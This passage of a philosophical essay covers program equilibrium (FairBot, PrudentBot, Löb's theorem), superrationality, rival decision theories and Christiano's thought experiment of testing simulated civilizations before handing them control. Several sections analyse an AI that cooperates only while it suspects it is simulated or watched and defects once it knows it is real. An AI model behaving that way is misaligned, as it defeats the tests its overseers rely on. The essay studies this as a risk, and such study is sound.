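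*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that reason about their opponents' behavior. This is the same Christiano who later wrote about good successors. One of the programs, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they would get stuck, each waiting for the other.

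The reason is a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a proof system can prove □*P* → *P*, where □*P* means "there is a proof of *P*", then it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there is a proof of *P*, both programs will find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. This follows from their source code, so the system can prove □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*, so both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The argument requires that the system prove only true statements, an assumption that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit in its derivation of the same result.

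Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain the idea behind Löb's theorem with a self-referential sentence: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Suppose the agents can verify this sentence. Then they can also verify that they will cooperate, and agents like FairBot cooperate once they have verified that. Verifying the sentence therefore leads to cooperation, so the sentence is true. This reasoning verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate.

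### Why the default matters

Mutual defection would have been just as consistent for two FairBots. They cooperate because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it will do so itself. Critch and colleagues compared FairBot with a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these trusting programs defect against each other, provided they can search through long enough proofs, because Löb's theorem now makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling.

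When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two suspicious programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect.

Giving an AI the benefit of the doubt can backfire. Two civilizations may both fail the test if each cedes control unless it can prove that the other would have refused, whereas both can pass if each keeps control unless it can prove that the other would have ceded it. A program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect is lenient only when it can't predict what its opponent will do. With proofs limited to ten characters, it can't even prove that a program which always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions which cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could start to defect when they become more transparent.

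Proof-based reasoning also helps with an old difficulty in Gauthier's theory. Gauthier recommended cooperating with those who would cooperate if you did. It was unclear what two people following this advice would do, because each might wait for the other. Critch and colleagues analyze a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and show that two copies of it cooperate.

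### Refusing the unconditional cooperator

FairBot still falls short of selective reversal, because it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

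They defend this apparent ingratitude with a deliberately silly example. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in the hospital, where it would have had a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it didn't. Formally, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that cooperates whatever you do. Nobody thinks you should cooperate in return by going to a party. The example shows that we owe nothing to a thing just because its behavior suits us. It is less convincing for an AI that helps everyone out of kindness. PrudentBot would get 4 against such an AI and leave it with 0, whereas humans who declined to give it the universe could still treat it well.

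Even PrudentBot does not fully satisfy selective reversal. It cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with anyone. If control passed along this chain, PrudentBot's caution would have achieved very little. A stricter program would also check how its opponent treats CooperateBot, but then someone could design a case one step further along the chain. Requiring matching source code does prevent this, but it excludes nearly everyone.

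Too strict a requirement can also prevent cooperation. Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent does. This program defects against DefectBot 95% of the time. Oesterheld shows that a PrudentBot which requires at least 90% defection against DefectBot will cooperate with this program, but one which requires 99% will defect. He also shows that FairBot, a suitably tolerant PrudentBot and this simulating program all cooperate with one another even though they reach their decisions in different ways, which is encouraging if we hope to reciprocate with minds unlike our own.

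But humans have no source code to show an AI, and a proof about a large neural network's behavior across all the relevant situations would be very different from a proof about a few lines of code. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet." Their results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations. Their work does establish that selective reversal can have a definite, cooperative answer despite being circular.

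### Agents that watch simulations of themselves

We can learn what an agent would do by simulating it, without having to prove anything. In the simplest arrangement, two AI agents watch a simulation of their own encounter and then make their real choices. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that the agents then defect. Having just watched a simulation, they know that they are the real ones, so nobody will react to what they do next.

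They propose making the simulation recursive. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so do the agents inside that one. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't run another simulation, so the chain eventually stops. The agents at the deepest level have nothing to watch and act immediately. The agents one level up see what those agents did and then act, and so on until the real agents choose. Only the real choices earn payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

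Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at some deeper level, in which case they defect. An agent about to act has a 1% chance of being real. If it defects, it gets 4 in that case. In the other 99% of cases the agents above it see the defection and defect in turn, which leaves its real counterpart with 1. Defecting is therefore worth

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03,

while cooperating is worth 3. The argument does not depend on superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should choose as if for all of them, because here the other agent actually observes what each one does.

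This removes the circularity, since each level depends only on deeper ones and the deepest depends on nothing. But it doesn't ensure a good outcome. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game with an uncertain end, and such games have many equilibria. If both agents start by defecting, they will defect at every level, and neither can gain by changing course alone. One agent could also extort the other, for instance by insisting that it defect and the other cooperate whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. So whether both agents pass or neither does still depends on their initial disposition.

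### What stays fixed when we imagine trading places

All of these methods predict what an agent will do in a specified game. The reversal condition doesn't specify one, so we have to decide how much of its actual knowledge, power and history the AI keeps, and whether it has anyone to fear.

History is the hardest of these to transfer. If we give the AI our whole history, including our evolution and upbringing, we have imagined a human being, who will pass or fail for human reasons. If it keeps its own history, it remembers that humans built it, which makes no sense in a world where it built us. The sensible course is to keep the values its history produced and drop the memories, so that gratitude or resentment toward its makers doesn't affect the answer.

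An AI's power includes its competence, which can change whether it passes. Suppose an AI values its own use of the universe at 1 and ours at 0.95. If we give it our 10% risk of extinction, keeping control is worth 0.9 to it and ceding control is worth 0.95, so it cedes and passes. But if it is a much better engineer than we are and would have run a risk of only 1%, keeping control is worth 0.99 and it fails, even though its attitude toward us is the same. We should hold our risk fixed, because Christiano asks whether an agent would cede control when it faces a gamble like ours, and because an AI could otherwise fail merely by being good at alignment.

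What the AI knows can also change the verdict. In the recursive simulation, an agent that cares only about its own payoff cooperates while it thinks it is probably simulated, because it expects 3 from cooperating and 1.03 from defecting. If it learns that it is real and that its opponent is about to cooperate, it defects, because defecting now gets it 4 instead of 3. If humans in charge of the world are unsure whether someone is simulating them to see how they behave, an AI that inherits this uncertainty in the imagined case may cede control to us, but it might keep everything if we stipulated that it knew it was real.

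Fear of retaliation has a similar effect. An AI might have let us inherit only because powerful neighbors punish civilizations that shut others out. It passes the test only if the imagined situation includes those neighbors.

The right specification depends on what we want the test for. If we want to predict how the AI will behave once it controls our universe, we should ask what it would do without fear or any suspicion of being observed, since it may soon have neither. If we want to know whether it would have kept its side of a fair exchange, we should assume it is as uncertain as we are about who would come first, because that uncertainty made the exchange attractive to both sides. Christiano's proposal relies on the exchange to justify generosity toward an alien mind, but whoever acts on the proposal also has to live with how the AI behaves afterward. An AI that would have ceded control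 only while it suspected someone was watching could satisfy the terms of the exchange and still be a dangerous successor.

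## Superrationality: why similar agents might cooperate

An agent that cannot read another's source code may still be able to predict the other by examining its own reasoning. Superrationality is based on the idea that if two agents think alike, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the other, and each can take this into account when it chooses. If this idea is sound, even a selfish agent has a reason to treat others well in a single encounter, so an AI with no concern for us might still meet the reversal condition.

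### Hofstadter's letter

AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, describes a simple choice that produces the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. Two players each either keep $1 (defect) or give the other player $3 (cooperate). They play only once, so nobody can later punish a player who keeps the dollar.

In *Metamagical Themas*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a larger version that he tried on twenty friends in 1983. Each friend sent him a single choice, C for cooperate or D for defect, which applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told his friends to earn as much as they could,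 without caring who came out ahead, and not to consult anyone.

He hoped they would all cooperate. He reasoned that if logic determines the right move, it determines the same move for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So the players will either all cooperate or all defect, and cooperating pays each of them $57 rather than $19. The players don't influence each other's choices. Similarly, if you first work out the division as 49 and then find your mistake, the other children's answers don't change, but you now expect them to be 39.

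Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over it but concluded that his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, defected without qualms. Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

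Scott Buresh came closest to the intended argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted very accurately that about a third of the players would cooperate. But he then treated the others' choices as fixed, calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected.

These results don't refute Hofstadter, whose argument is about players who know they are all following it, but they suggest that such players are rare. A cooperator who had defected against the same nineteen opponents would have earned 5 × $5 + 14 × $1 = $39 instead of $15. As J. V. Howard points out, the argument from similarity requires a player to recognize that the opponent is rational and much like himself, while the argument for defecting doesn't require the opponent to be rational.

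Thinking alike can also make cooperation harder. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems obvious until you wonder whether somebody might waver. If that thought makes you waver, it probably makes the others waver too, which is a much better reason to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever players would succumb to it faster than slow ones.

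His method also requires a symmetric game, since it compares only the outcomes in which everybody makes the same choice. Humans and an AI would rarely be in such a game. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to players in unequal positions by repeatedly discarding any outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee. In the game with $1 and $3, each player can guarantee $1 by keeping it, so we discard the two outcomes in which someone gets nothing. With only two outcomes left, giving guarantees $3, so we discard the one in which both keep. In some games, the procedure leaves no outcome. It also assumes that each player would have predicted the other correctly whatever the other chose, which is a strong assumption when a human faces an unfamiliar mind.

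### Three ways to play against a twin

Decision theorists disagree about whether similarity should matter, and they often argue about it using a thought experiment about twins. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, who reason the same way but choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

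Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect her twin, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons identically, and they each leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could be almost certain that her twin had too, so she cooperates, and they each get $1 million.

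Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that looked best before the agent learned which situation she was in. It also recommends cooperating with a twin. It differs from evidential theory when the agent already knows what her choice would otherwise have been evidence about. Suppose one of the two civilizations in the earlier veil-of-ignorance example learns that it came first. Keeping control is then worth 0.9 to it and handing over control is worth nothing, since it cares only about its own use of the universe. A civilization that follows causal theory keeps control. So does one that follows evidential theory, at least if these are the only two civilizations, because the second never gets to choose. An updateless civilization hands over control, because that was the better shared policy before either knew which would come first.

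Yudkowsky and Soares propose a closely related theory, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results everywhere the function is computed. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe must show the same total if they add the same numbers. Similarly, the agent can't coherently imagine that she defects while a twin who computes the same function cooperates.

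### How much similarity is enough

Real agents are rarely twins, so it helps to know how much similarity the argument needs. Suppose helping costs you *k* and gives the other player *b*. With probability *c* the other player mirrors your choice, and otherwise they act independently, helping with some probability *q*. If you help, you expect

*b*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*) − *k*,

and if you don't, you expect *b*(1 − *c*)*q*. The difference is *cb* − *k*, so evidential reasoning favors helping when

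*cb* > *k*.

In the game where players keep $1 or give $3, *b* = 3 and *k* = 1, so *c* must exceed one third. With an exact twin, *c* = 1 and helping gains you $2 on average. If *c* is 0.2, helping loses you 40 cents on average. The probability *q* has dropped out, so all that matters is how much your own choice changes what you expect from the other player. On this argument, someone who expects strangers to be generous has no more reason to help than someone who expects them to be mean.

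The larger the group, the less alike its members need to be for cooperation to be worthwhile. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) simplifies Hofstadter's game so that each of twenty players either takes $5 or gives $2 to every other player. If each of the other nineteen mirrors you with probability *c*, cooperating brings you an extra 19 × $2 × *c* = $38*c* on average and costs you $5, so it pays when *c* is above about 0.13. With enough players, even a very slight resemblance would be enough, which is why some people apply the argument to distant civilizations.

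Oesterheld gives two versions of his game. In one, the organizer tells the players that they are all highly rational, and in the other that they all think in similar ways about strange problems. The first version might cover both humans and an AI, since an AI could be very rational without thinking as we do. But this requires a correct answer that both sides will find, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it is. A human who cooperates after reading some decision theory has learned something about how other people who read it will choose, but probably much less about how an AI will.

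Nobody has a good way to measure *c* between minds that have never met. Christiano thinks it is probably not zero but could plausibly be extremely small. Other evidence tends to shrink it further, so once you have watched a hundred people play, you learn very little from your own choice about what the next person will do. Oesterheld therefore thinks superrationality matters little between agents on Earth, who usually know a lot about each other. AI systems may be an exception, since one system can meet thousands of copies of itself, but that is a reason for the copies to cooperate with each other and not with us.

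### Drescher's golden rule

The computer scientist Gary Drescher has tried to derive something like morality from this kind of reasoning. His 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, starts with a deterministic universe. He defines a property P, which the universe had a billion years ago if the laws of physics, applied to its state at that time, lead to your raising your right hand now. If you want the universe to have had P, you only need to raise your hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but you have a choice about whether the universe had P in the same sense that you have a choice about raising your hand.

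Drescher then applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who can both find the correct solution. If I cooperate, then correct solvers cooperate, so my opponent does too. He extends the argument to cases where the person I help is not the person who helps me. My decision about a stranger may match somebody else's decision about me, even if that person never hears what I did and I already know that they helped. The resulting rule is to act toward others as I would like others to act toward me in similar situations, which Drescher says is "beginning to sound a little like the Golden Rule".

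Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* develops the same ideas at length. The reviewer Tom Clark explains that the argument relies on a "subjunctive means-end relation", a link between an act and a desired state of affairs that the act doesn't cause. Clark admits that he didn't find the argument intuitive on a first reading, but adds that this has no bearing on whether it is correct.

Hare's argument has no force against a machine that makes no moral judgments. Drescher's could still apply, because the machine only has to have a goal and expect other agents to decide as it does. A paperclip maximizer might then spare a weaker civilization in the hope that agents like itself are sparing others who make paperclips. But the argument weakens if the machine has less reason to expect that others decide as it does. Drescher acknowledged that he was assuming players who are perfectly rational and know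 that the others are too. He hoped that a weaker link between the choices of less rational players would still justify cooperation, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

Drescher's rule also differs from the ordinary golden rule because it depends on what others in fact do if I act in a certain way, rather than on how I would want someone to treat me. If I became convinced that nobody's choices resembled mine, I would still have the ordinary rule's reason to be kind but would lose Drescher's.

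### Correlation and reciprocity

Christiano separates two reasons to cooperate that people often confuse, correlation between the players' choices and kindness toward the other player. In his example, two civilizations see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again, and each sends one player. A player who cooperates accepts a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Because the risk to the other player is twice the risk to oneself, correlation alone justifies cooperating if it is above one half. Christiano adds kindness to correlation, so if I value the other player's survival at 0.3 of my own, a correlation a little above 0.2 is enough.

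Correlation in his sense means that two decisions resemble each other because the deciders do. Hofstadter was hoping for this. Reciprocity can work between completely different agents, but it requires the other player to predict what I will do and to cooperate only if they expect me to cooperate. My choice is then evidence about their prediction, and so about their action. FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove its opponent will, reciprocates in this way.

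Reciprocity fits the same formula. Suppose the other player predicts my choice with accuracy *p* and then does what they predict I will do. They help with probability *p* if I help and 1 − *p* if I don't, so 2*p* − 1 replaces *c*. With *b* = 3 and *k* = 1, helping pays when *p* is above two thirds. If there is only an even chance that the other player is a reciprocator, and otherwise their choice doesn't depend on mine, *p* must be above five sixths.

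Christiano doubts that humans can predict one another well enough for reciprocity alone to give them much reason to cooperate in a case like the wormhole. Such prediction would take much more skill than we have, though not a literal simulation. A causal decision theorist has even less incentive, because she has a reason to cooperate only if the other side predicts her by running a simulation detailed enough that she might be inside it.

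The distinction is sometimes blurry. People may be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind to kind people, and it is hard to say whether an inherited habit like this counts as a prediction. Christiano classifies it as reciprocity.

The selective version of the reversal condition is a form of reciprocity, because it requires the AI to cede control only to those who would do the same. An AI very unlike us could still pass. However, a very intelligent AI might predict humans accurately while we could hardly predict it at all. We would then have a strong reason to deal fairly with an AI that reciprocates, but the AI would have little reason to deal fairly with us, because our treatment of it would barely depend on what it was going to do.

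### The case for defecting anyway

The causal theorist makes the argument that kept Nagel awake. My choice has no influence on the other player's, and whatever the other player chooses, I do better by defecting. The usual reply is that people who reason this way end up poorer. A causal theorist playing against her twin, for example, leaves with $1,000 when she could have had $1 million.

Philosophers have mostly debated this through Newcomb's problem, which David Lewis showed in 1979 to be the same decision as the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theorists still take both, because their choice can't change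 what is already in the opaque box. They can say that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrational people, and that this doesn't make irrationality wise. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could reward any foolish rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, however they decide, and that anyone can take one box.

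I find another example harder for the causal theorist to answer. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an FAQ on a web forum, takes it from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Bob has a slip of paper on which is written that the past state of the world causes you to take Bet 2. If this is true, Bet 1 wins you $10 and Bet 2 wins you $1. If it is false, Bet 1 loses you $1 and Bet 2 loses you $10. You can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better whether the slip is true or false, so Ahmed argues that any genuine causal theory must recommend Bet 1. But the slip is false if you take Bet 1, so you lose $1, and true if you take Bet 2, so you win $1.

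Causal theorists have tried to amend their theory to handle Ahmed's example, and some question whether it is a genuine decision problem. Many academic philosophers also still support causal decision theory. Even if Ahmed is right, his example involves a perfect correlation. It shows that ignoring the evidence your choice provides can be a mistake, but not that your choice provides much evidence about a stranger.

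### Knowing your own motives

Evidential theory has a famous problem of its own. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Choosing to smoke would then be evidence of having the lesion, so evidential theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, even though quitting wouldn't protect them. Its defenders answer that the lesion works by making people want to smoke. Someone who notices this desire, or "tickle", already has the evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it, so she may as well smoke.

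This reply may also remove the case for cooperation. If I know my own motives before I choose, I already know whatever I can infer from them about people like me, so my choice seems to add no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of evidential theory with this defense takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what makes the two choices alike. In the smoking case it is a desire, which I can notice before I choose. With a twin it is the whole course of reasoning, and I don't know where that will lead until I finish it, just as a child who knows she is good at division still has to work out the answer. So with a near-copy, much of the correlation should remain even after careful introspection.

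Much less of the correlation will remain between ordinary people. Buresh found that he leaned toward cooperating a third of the time and used this to predict the others. His final decision then gave him little further evidence about what they would do. The *c* in the formula has to be the correlation that remains once a player knows her own temperament and inclinations, and among Hofstadter's friends it may have been close to zero.

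Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a test for telling the two kinds of case apart, which is whether a causal theorist would bind herself to a choice in advance. If she can bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes a prediction, she will do so at once, because the prediction depends on what she is going to do, and binding herself makes the million more likely. She will refuse to bind herself never to smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on what she is going to do, so binding herself won't protect her from cancer.

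### Schwarz's blackmailer

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory with a case of blackmail. Suppose someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1. You will never face anything similar again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

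Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he denies that functional decision theorists simply do better. They may do better over a lifetime if blackmailers can recognize them and leave them alone, but among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Who does better also depends on the world they live in. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in a box only for people who would have taken *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Here the one-boxers end up with $1,000 and the two-boxers with $1,001,000. One of his readers answered that such demons are rare, whereas people decide whether to trust each other based on character all the time. That seems right about human life, though we have no comparable experience of how civilizations and AI systems treat one another.

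A more technical complaint is that the theory is unfinished. It requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so we need some other account of what would follow, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one. This matters a great deal for agents that are similar but not identical. We know that an exact copy runs the same function as the original, but nobody can yet say whether a human and an AI are computing the same function.

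Schwarz suggests that a simpler way to build cooperative agents is to make them care about each other. In the game with $1 and $3, a causal theorist who values the other player's dollar at more than a third of her own will give regardless of what the other player does. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to concern rather than correlation. She doesn't need to resemble or predict the other player, and her concern doesn't disappear when she learns more about herself.

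Schwarz's blackmail example also bears on whether to hand over control. A civilization that knows it came first is in much the same position as someone who has already received the threat. Under updateless reasoning, it should give up the universe anyway. Schwarz could reply that coming second is not an option for it, just as avoiding the threat is not an option for the person being blackmailed. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* defends a general principle behind this reply, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Defenders of functional decision theory answer that if the blackmailer makes predictions by imagining you in detail, you can't be sure that you aren't the imagined version, whose refusal would prevent the threat. Schwarz says he is quite sure that he is the real one. A civilization with good reason to doubt that it is real would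 have a reason to be generous that his objection doesn't address.

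## Christiano's exchange between simulated civilizations

Christiano describes a way of building AI that would give a civilization good reason to doubt its own reality. Engineers would evolve a whole civilization inside a computer, rather than program or train an AI, and then decide whether to let that civilization inherit the world. He calls the method hideously intractable and doesn't expect anyone to try it, but he uses it to argue that a civilization might gain by ceding control to strangers.

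### Evolving an heir

The engineers start with a simulation of the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it when necessary, until it produces a civilization of creatures about as intelligent as humans. They stop when that civilization is slightly less mature than ours. They then test whether it would cede control to aliens it had simulated rather than accept a risk of extinction. If it would, they show it the real world and give it control. Otherwise, they try another civilization.

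The plan makes sense only if the heirs would run a smaller risk than we do. One reader asked how a less mature civilization could also be more powerful. Christiano answered that it would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than us, so it could overtake us soon after the handover. Its population could be much larger, and an ecological disaster wouldn't harm it directly. It would also have an easier alignment problem, because its members wouldn't think much more slowly than the AI they built. These advantages are plausible, although an AI can outwit its makers without being faster than they are. If the heirs still faced a 10% chance of extinction, ceding control to them would be worth at most 0.9, which is also the expected value of keeping it.

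If every civilization followed the plan, the result would be what Christiano calls an interstellar shuffle. Each civilization would give up its home, but others like it would inherit new homes from the aliens who simulated them. Christiano thinks this is much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

### Nice and mean civilizations

Some civilizations won't take part. Those that would pass the test are nice in Christiano's sense, and we can call the others mean. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, 100 with nice civilizations and 900 with mean ones. Anyone who keeps a planet has a 10% chance of going extinct. Simulated civilizations turn out nice as often as natural ones do, and those that inherit a planet run no further risk. The planets then end up as follows:

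| What the nice civilizations do | Planets held by nice civilizations | Planets held by mean civilizations | Planets lost to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their planets | 90 | 810 | 100 |
| Cede to any civilization they simulate | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Cede only to nice civilizations | 100 | 810 | 90 |

Without screening, the nice civilizations save ten planets from extinction but give 90 of their 100 to mean civilizations. Christiano notes that this transfer is acceptable under some moral views but not under many others. With screening, the nice civilizations exchange planets only among themselves, and the mean ones still face the risk of extinction.

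*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* complains that the proposal relies heavily on the word "nice" and that Christiano isn't very specific about how to detect niceness. The definition is fairly exact, since it concerns a single choice, but it is narrow. A civilization could make that choice while treating its own members horribly.

Screening takes more resources when nice civilizations are rare. If one civilization in ten passes, the engineers need ten runs on average to find one. Each nice civilization gains a tenth of a planet from the exchange, so the search is worthwhile only if each run uses resources worth less than a hundredth of a planet. Christiano thinks the calculation otherwise doesn't depend very much on how many civilizations are nice.

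That is true only if the test is extremely accurate. Suppose it passes every nice civilization but also one mean civilization in ten. For every 100 nice civilizations that pass, 90 mean ones do too, so the nice civilizations in the example end up with only about 53 planets. They would have had 90 if they had never joined the exchange. To do better, they need a test that passes no more than about 1.2% of mean civilizations. If half of all civilizations were nice, they could tolerate an error rate of 11%.

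Christiano suggests running the test with less computation by simulating many individuals and small groups as they make the most relevant decisions. He imagines that someone could predict what the modern human world would do without simulating more than 100,000 people at a time. The creatures would have to believe they had evolved naturally, so the engineers might evolve them under convenient conditions and then move them to a world with a convincing sky and fossil record.

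The exchange also has a moral downside. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* points out that the creatures could probably suffer, and that their simulators might feel little empathy for them. Rerunning evolution ten times could mean ten histories of predation and disease, and the engineers would have to decide what to do with the nine civilizations that failed. Switching them off would destroy nine civilizations for being unwilling to trust strangers, while keeping them running would mean paying for the computers.

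### The updateless argument

For a civilization that follows updateless decision theory, and so chooses the policy that looked best before it knew its situation, the argument has five premises:

1. The simulated civilization comes from the same range of possible civilizations as its simulators, so either could have been in the other's place.
2. It would run a much smaller risk with the planet than its simulators would.
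3. The simulators can tell whether it is nice.
4. Other civilizations that reason as we do will adopt the same policy.
5. We should judge a policy by how it works out for civilizations like ours wherever they are, including inside computers.

If these are true, ceding control to nice civilizations is worth 1 − *s*, where *s* is the total value lost to the search, and keeping control is worth 0.9. A civilization should therefore join the exchange if *s* is below 0.1.

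The fifth premise is hard to accept for anyone who knows they are outside the simulation, because we would lose our planet and the benefit would go to civilizations like ours in alien computers. One reader distinguished successors that are directly good, because they do things we value with our part of the universe, from successors that are indirectly good, because when we cede control to them, aligned AI tends to gain control somewhere else. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he thought the distinction was muddled.

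Another complication with the first premise is that a particular nice civilization could lose from the exchange even if nice civilizations gain on average. Simulators have a reason to prefer civilizations that evolve quickly on small computers, so a nice civilization that took four billion years to evolve on a large, complicated planet might give up its home and very rarely inherit another.

### The argument that we may be inside

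Christiano thinks a similar argument should persuade even a causal decision theorist, who cares only about what her choice causes. We don't have much reason to believe that we are outside a simulation, deciding whether to create aliens. We might be inside one that someone is running to test whether we are nice. In that case, trying to create aliens could get us released, though it may take a lot of resources if we are in fact outside.

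Let *p* be the probability that we are inside, *a* the amount by which being willing to cede raises our chance of release, *V* the value of release, and *C* the cost of ceding if we are outside. Being willing to cede is worthwhile if

*paV* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

We can estimate *p* from the example with 1,000 planets. The 100 nice civilizations each simulate ten others on average, so there are 1,000 civilizations inside computers and 1,000 outside. If we are equally likely to be any of them, *p* is one half. It would still be one half if nice civilizations were rarer, because each would have to run more simulations to find an heir. But if no civilization ran simulations, *p* would be zero, so the argument works only if some civilizations already accept it or have other reasons to take part. The tests Christiano proposes that need less computation would also reduce *p*, because they simulate fewer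 whole civilizations.

Suppose a selfish civilization values a planet at 1 and expects nothing if it stays inside. Then *V* is 1. If it is outside, ceding costs it the 0.9 it could expect from keeping its planet, plus the cost of the search, so *C* is 0.9 + *s*. With *p* at one half, the condition becomes

*a* > 0.9 + *s*.

If the search lowers the payoff by 0.05, being willing to cede must raise the chance of release by more than 95 percentage points. Christiano describes the bargain as pretty attractive and probably better than a 10% risk of extinction. With these numbers, a selfish civilization should accept it only if the test is almost perfect. If the civilization might also have a decent life inside the simulation without being released, *V* is lower and the bargain is worse.

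Concern for the aliens makes the condition easier to meet, but by less than we might expect. Suppose we value a nice alien civilization's use of a planet at 0.8. If we are outside, we then lose 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.8 = 0.15 by ceding. But release is now worth only 0.2 to us, because another nice civilization would get the planet if we didn't. So *a* must still be above 0.75.

One reader worried that someone who values aliens for their own sake and also follows updateless decision theory might count the same intuition twice and end up too generous. Christiano partly agreed, saying that if he learned that decision theory explained his attraction to the golden rule, he would treat that attraction as weaker evidence about what he values, though he might endorse some of the double counting.

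Christiano adds that the causal argument depends on how well the simulators can judge our intentions, and on whether we could look nice but then defect. Defection is especially tempting at the last step. If everyone knows that simulators release a civilization just before it hands over its planet, a civilization that reaches that point without being released can infer that it isn't in a simulation. A selfish causal theorist would then keep the planet. Simulators who foresee this won't release the simulated civilization. They could solve this by staging the whole handover with a fake alien civilization, so that even at the last step the civilization couldn't tell whether it was simulated.

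### Predicting what the aliens would do

Several of Christiano's readers doubted that anyone could carry out the test. One pointed out that a civilization running inside our computers must use less computing power than we have, and any civilization it simulates must use less still. If each devoted a tenth of its computing power to simulation, the civilization we simulate would have a tenth of ours, and the one it simulates would have a hundredth. With perfect simulation, we could therefore hand control only to a smaller civilization, which could hand it only to one smaller still. To give control to a civilization as large as our own, we would have to predict its behavior without running it in full.

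*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* asks why this matters, since the simulators can give the inner civilization a fixed share of their computing power. But that civilization has to build its own simulation as part of the test, and it may fail just because its computers are too slow. The commentary itself mentions another danger, that glitches from the extra load might show the creatures that they are in a simulation.

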